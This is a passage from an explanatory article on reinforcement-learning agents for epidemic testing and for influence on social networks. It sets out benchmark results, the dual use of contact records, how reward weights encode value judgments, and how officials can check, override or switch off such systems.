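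The table shows the percentage of people persuaded by the end, first for RLGN and then for the best of five other methods. The researchers tried three rules for how influence spreads. Repeated attempts by the same contact become less effective under the first rule and stay equally effective under the second. Under the third, people change their minds once the combined pressure from their contacts passes a threshold.

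| Network | Weakening attempts | Constant attempts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors (CA-GrQc) | 10.2 / 8.7 | 48.9 / 48.7 | 7.1 / 5.2 |
| Co-authors (CA-HepTh) | 9.1 / 9.2 | 59.5 / 58.3 | 5.7 / 3.1 |
| Email | 31.3 / 31.8 | 74.2 / 74.3 | 21.8 / 18.4 |
| Music service (GEMSEC-RO) | 5.8 / 0.25 | 71.6 / 37.5 | 1.98 / 0.019 |

RLGN did much better than the best simple method on the music network and led on all four networks under the threshold rule. In most other comparisons, they performed about equally well. Meirom and colleagues attribute RLGN's larger lead under the threshold rule to patterns in people's resistance and the strength of their connections, which an agent can learn through training.

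The researchers used the same basic method for the opposite purpose by changing the reward and the model of how something spreads. A government could use contact records collected for an epidemic to choose whom to persuade to get vaccinated, or to work out whose arrest would do most to stop a protest. Restricting access to the algorithm would offer limited protection, because choosing well-connected people often worked about as well on the email network. Limiting who may use the records, and for how long, would be more effective.

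### Who decides and who can stop the system

Choosing any reward means judging how much health, income and liberty are worth. Peng and Perrault acknowledge that the relative importance of preventing transmission, avoiding needless isolation and saving resources is often unclear at first and may change during an outbreak. In their main setting, the threshold for quarantine is a risk of about 9%, so about ten out of eleven people just above the threshold are healthy. If a government doubled the weight on needless quarantine, the threshold would rise to about 17%.

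Ministers also weigh deaths against lockdowns, often without stating how, so an explicit weight in a reward function can make a decision easier to challenge. In one study in the survey by Liu and colleagues, one death counts as much as two and a half days of lockdown in one region, a figure that a parliament could debate. But explicit weights cover only the effects someone thought to include, and those in PandemicSimulator left out political consequences.

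Ethical standards require more than a good total score. The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in 1984, allow governments to limit certain rights to protect public health only if the measure is lawful, necessary and the least restrictive available. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health states that people should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. An agent that outputs only a ranking of people or a stage of restriction does little to help an official judge whether a milder measure would be enough. An advisory system could at least show the predicted results of several alternatives.

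Officials can also check whether a system behaves sensibly when its inputs change. Neural networks can mistakenly recommend more tests when tests become more expensive, so Peng and Perrault penalize this mistake during training. The penalty makes their agent's advice more consistent, but it doesn't show that any particular recommendation is right.

An agent's recommendations are hardest to check when it proposes restrictions before anyone is visibly ill. Officials who wait for proof lose much of the benefit of acting early, but if they act and no outbreak follows, they cannot tell whether they prevented one or responded to a false alarm. They could instead ask the agent to predict what random testing would find, and then run the tests. Suppose it predicts that 1% of a district is infected. If that is correct, accurate tests of 500 randomly chosen people would find at least one infection 99%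 of the time, compared with only 5% of the time if one person in 10,000 were infected. Testing might take a day or two, and finding no infections would be a strong reason to reject the recommendation.

Unlike an advisory system, which has no effect if officials ignore it, an autonomous one continues until somebody intervenes. A government would therefore have to decide in advance who may stop it and what happens next. If switching off the program also lifted every restriction, officials might be afraid to do it during an outbreak. To avoid this, a base policy that they already understand could take over.

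Rejecting individual recommendations can also do harm, because an agent may plan assuming that people will follow its later recommendations. In the five-person network, the better plan was to test Cara, then Ben, then Cara again. An official might cancel Cara's second test as wasteful, since she had tested negative two days earlier. The expected number of further infections by the end of that day would then rise from 0.19 to about 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 from testing Ben first. No official overrules the agent in any of the simulated experiments, so the results don't show how well a learned policy works when people follow only part of its advice.
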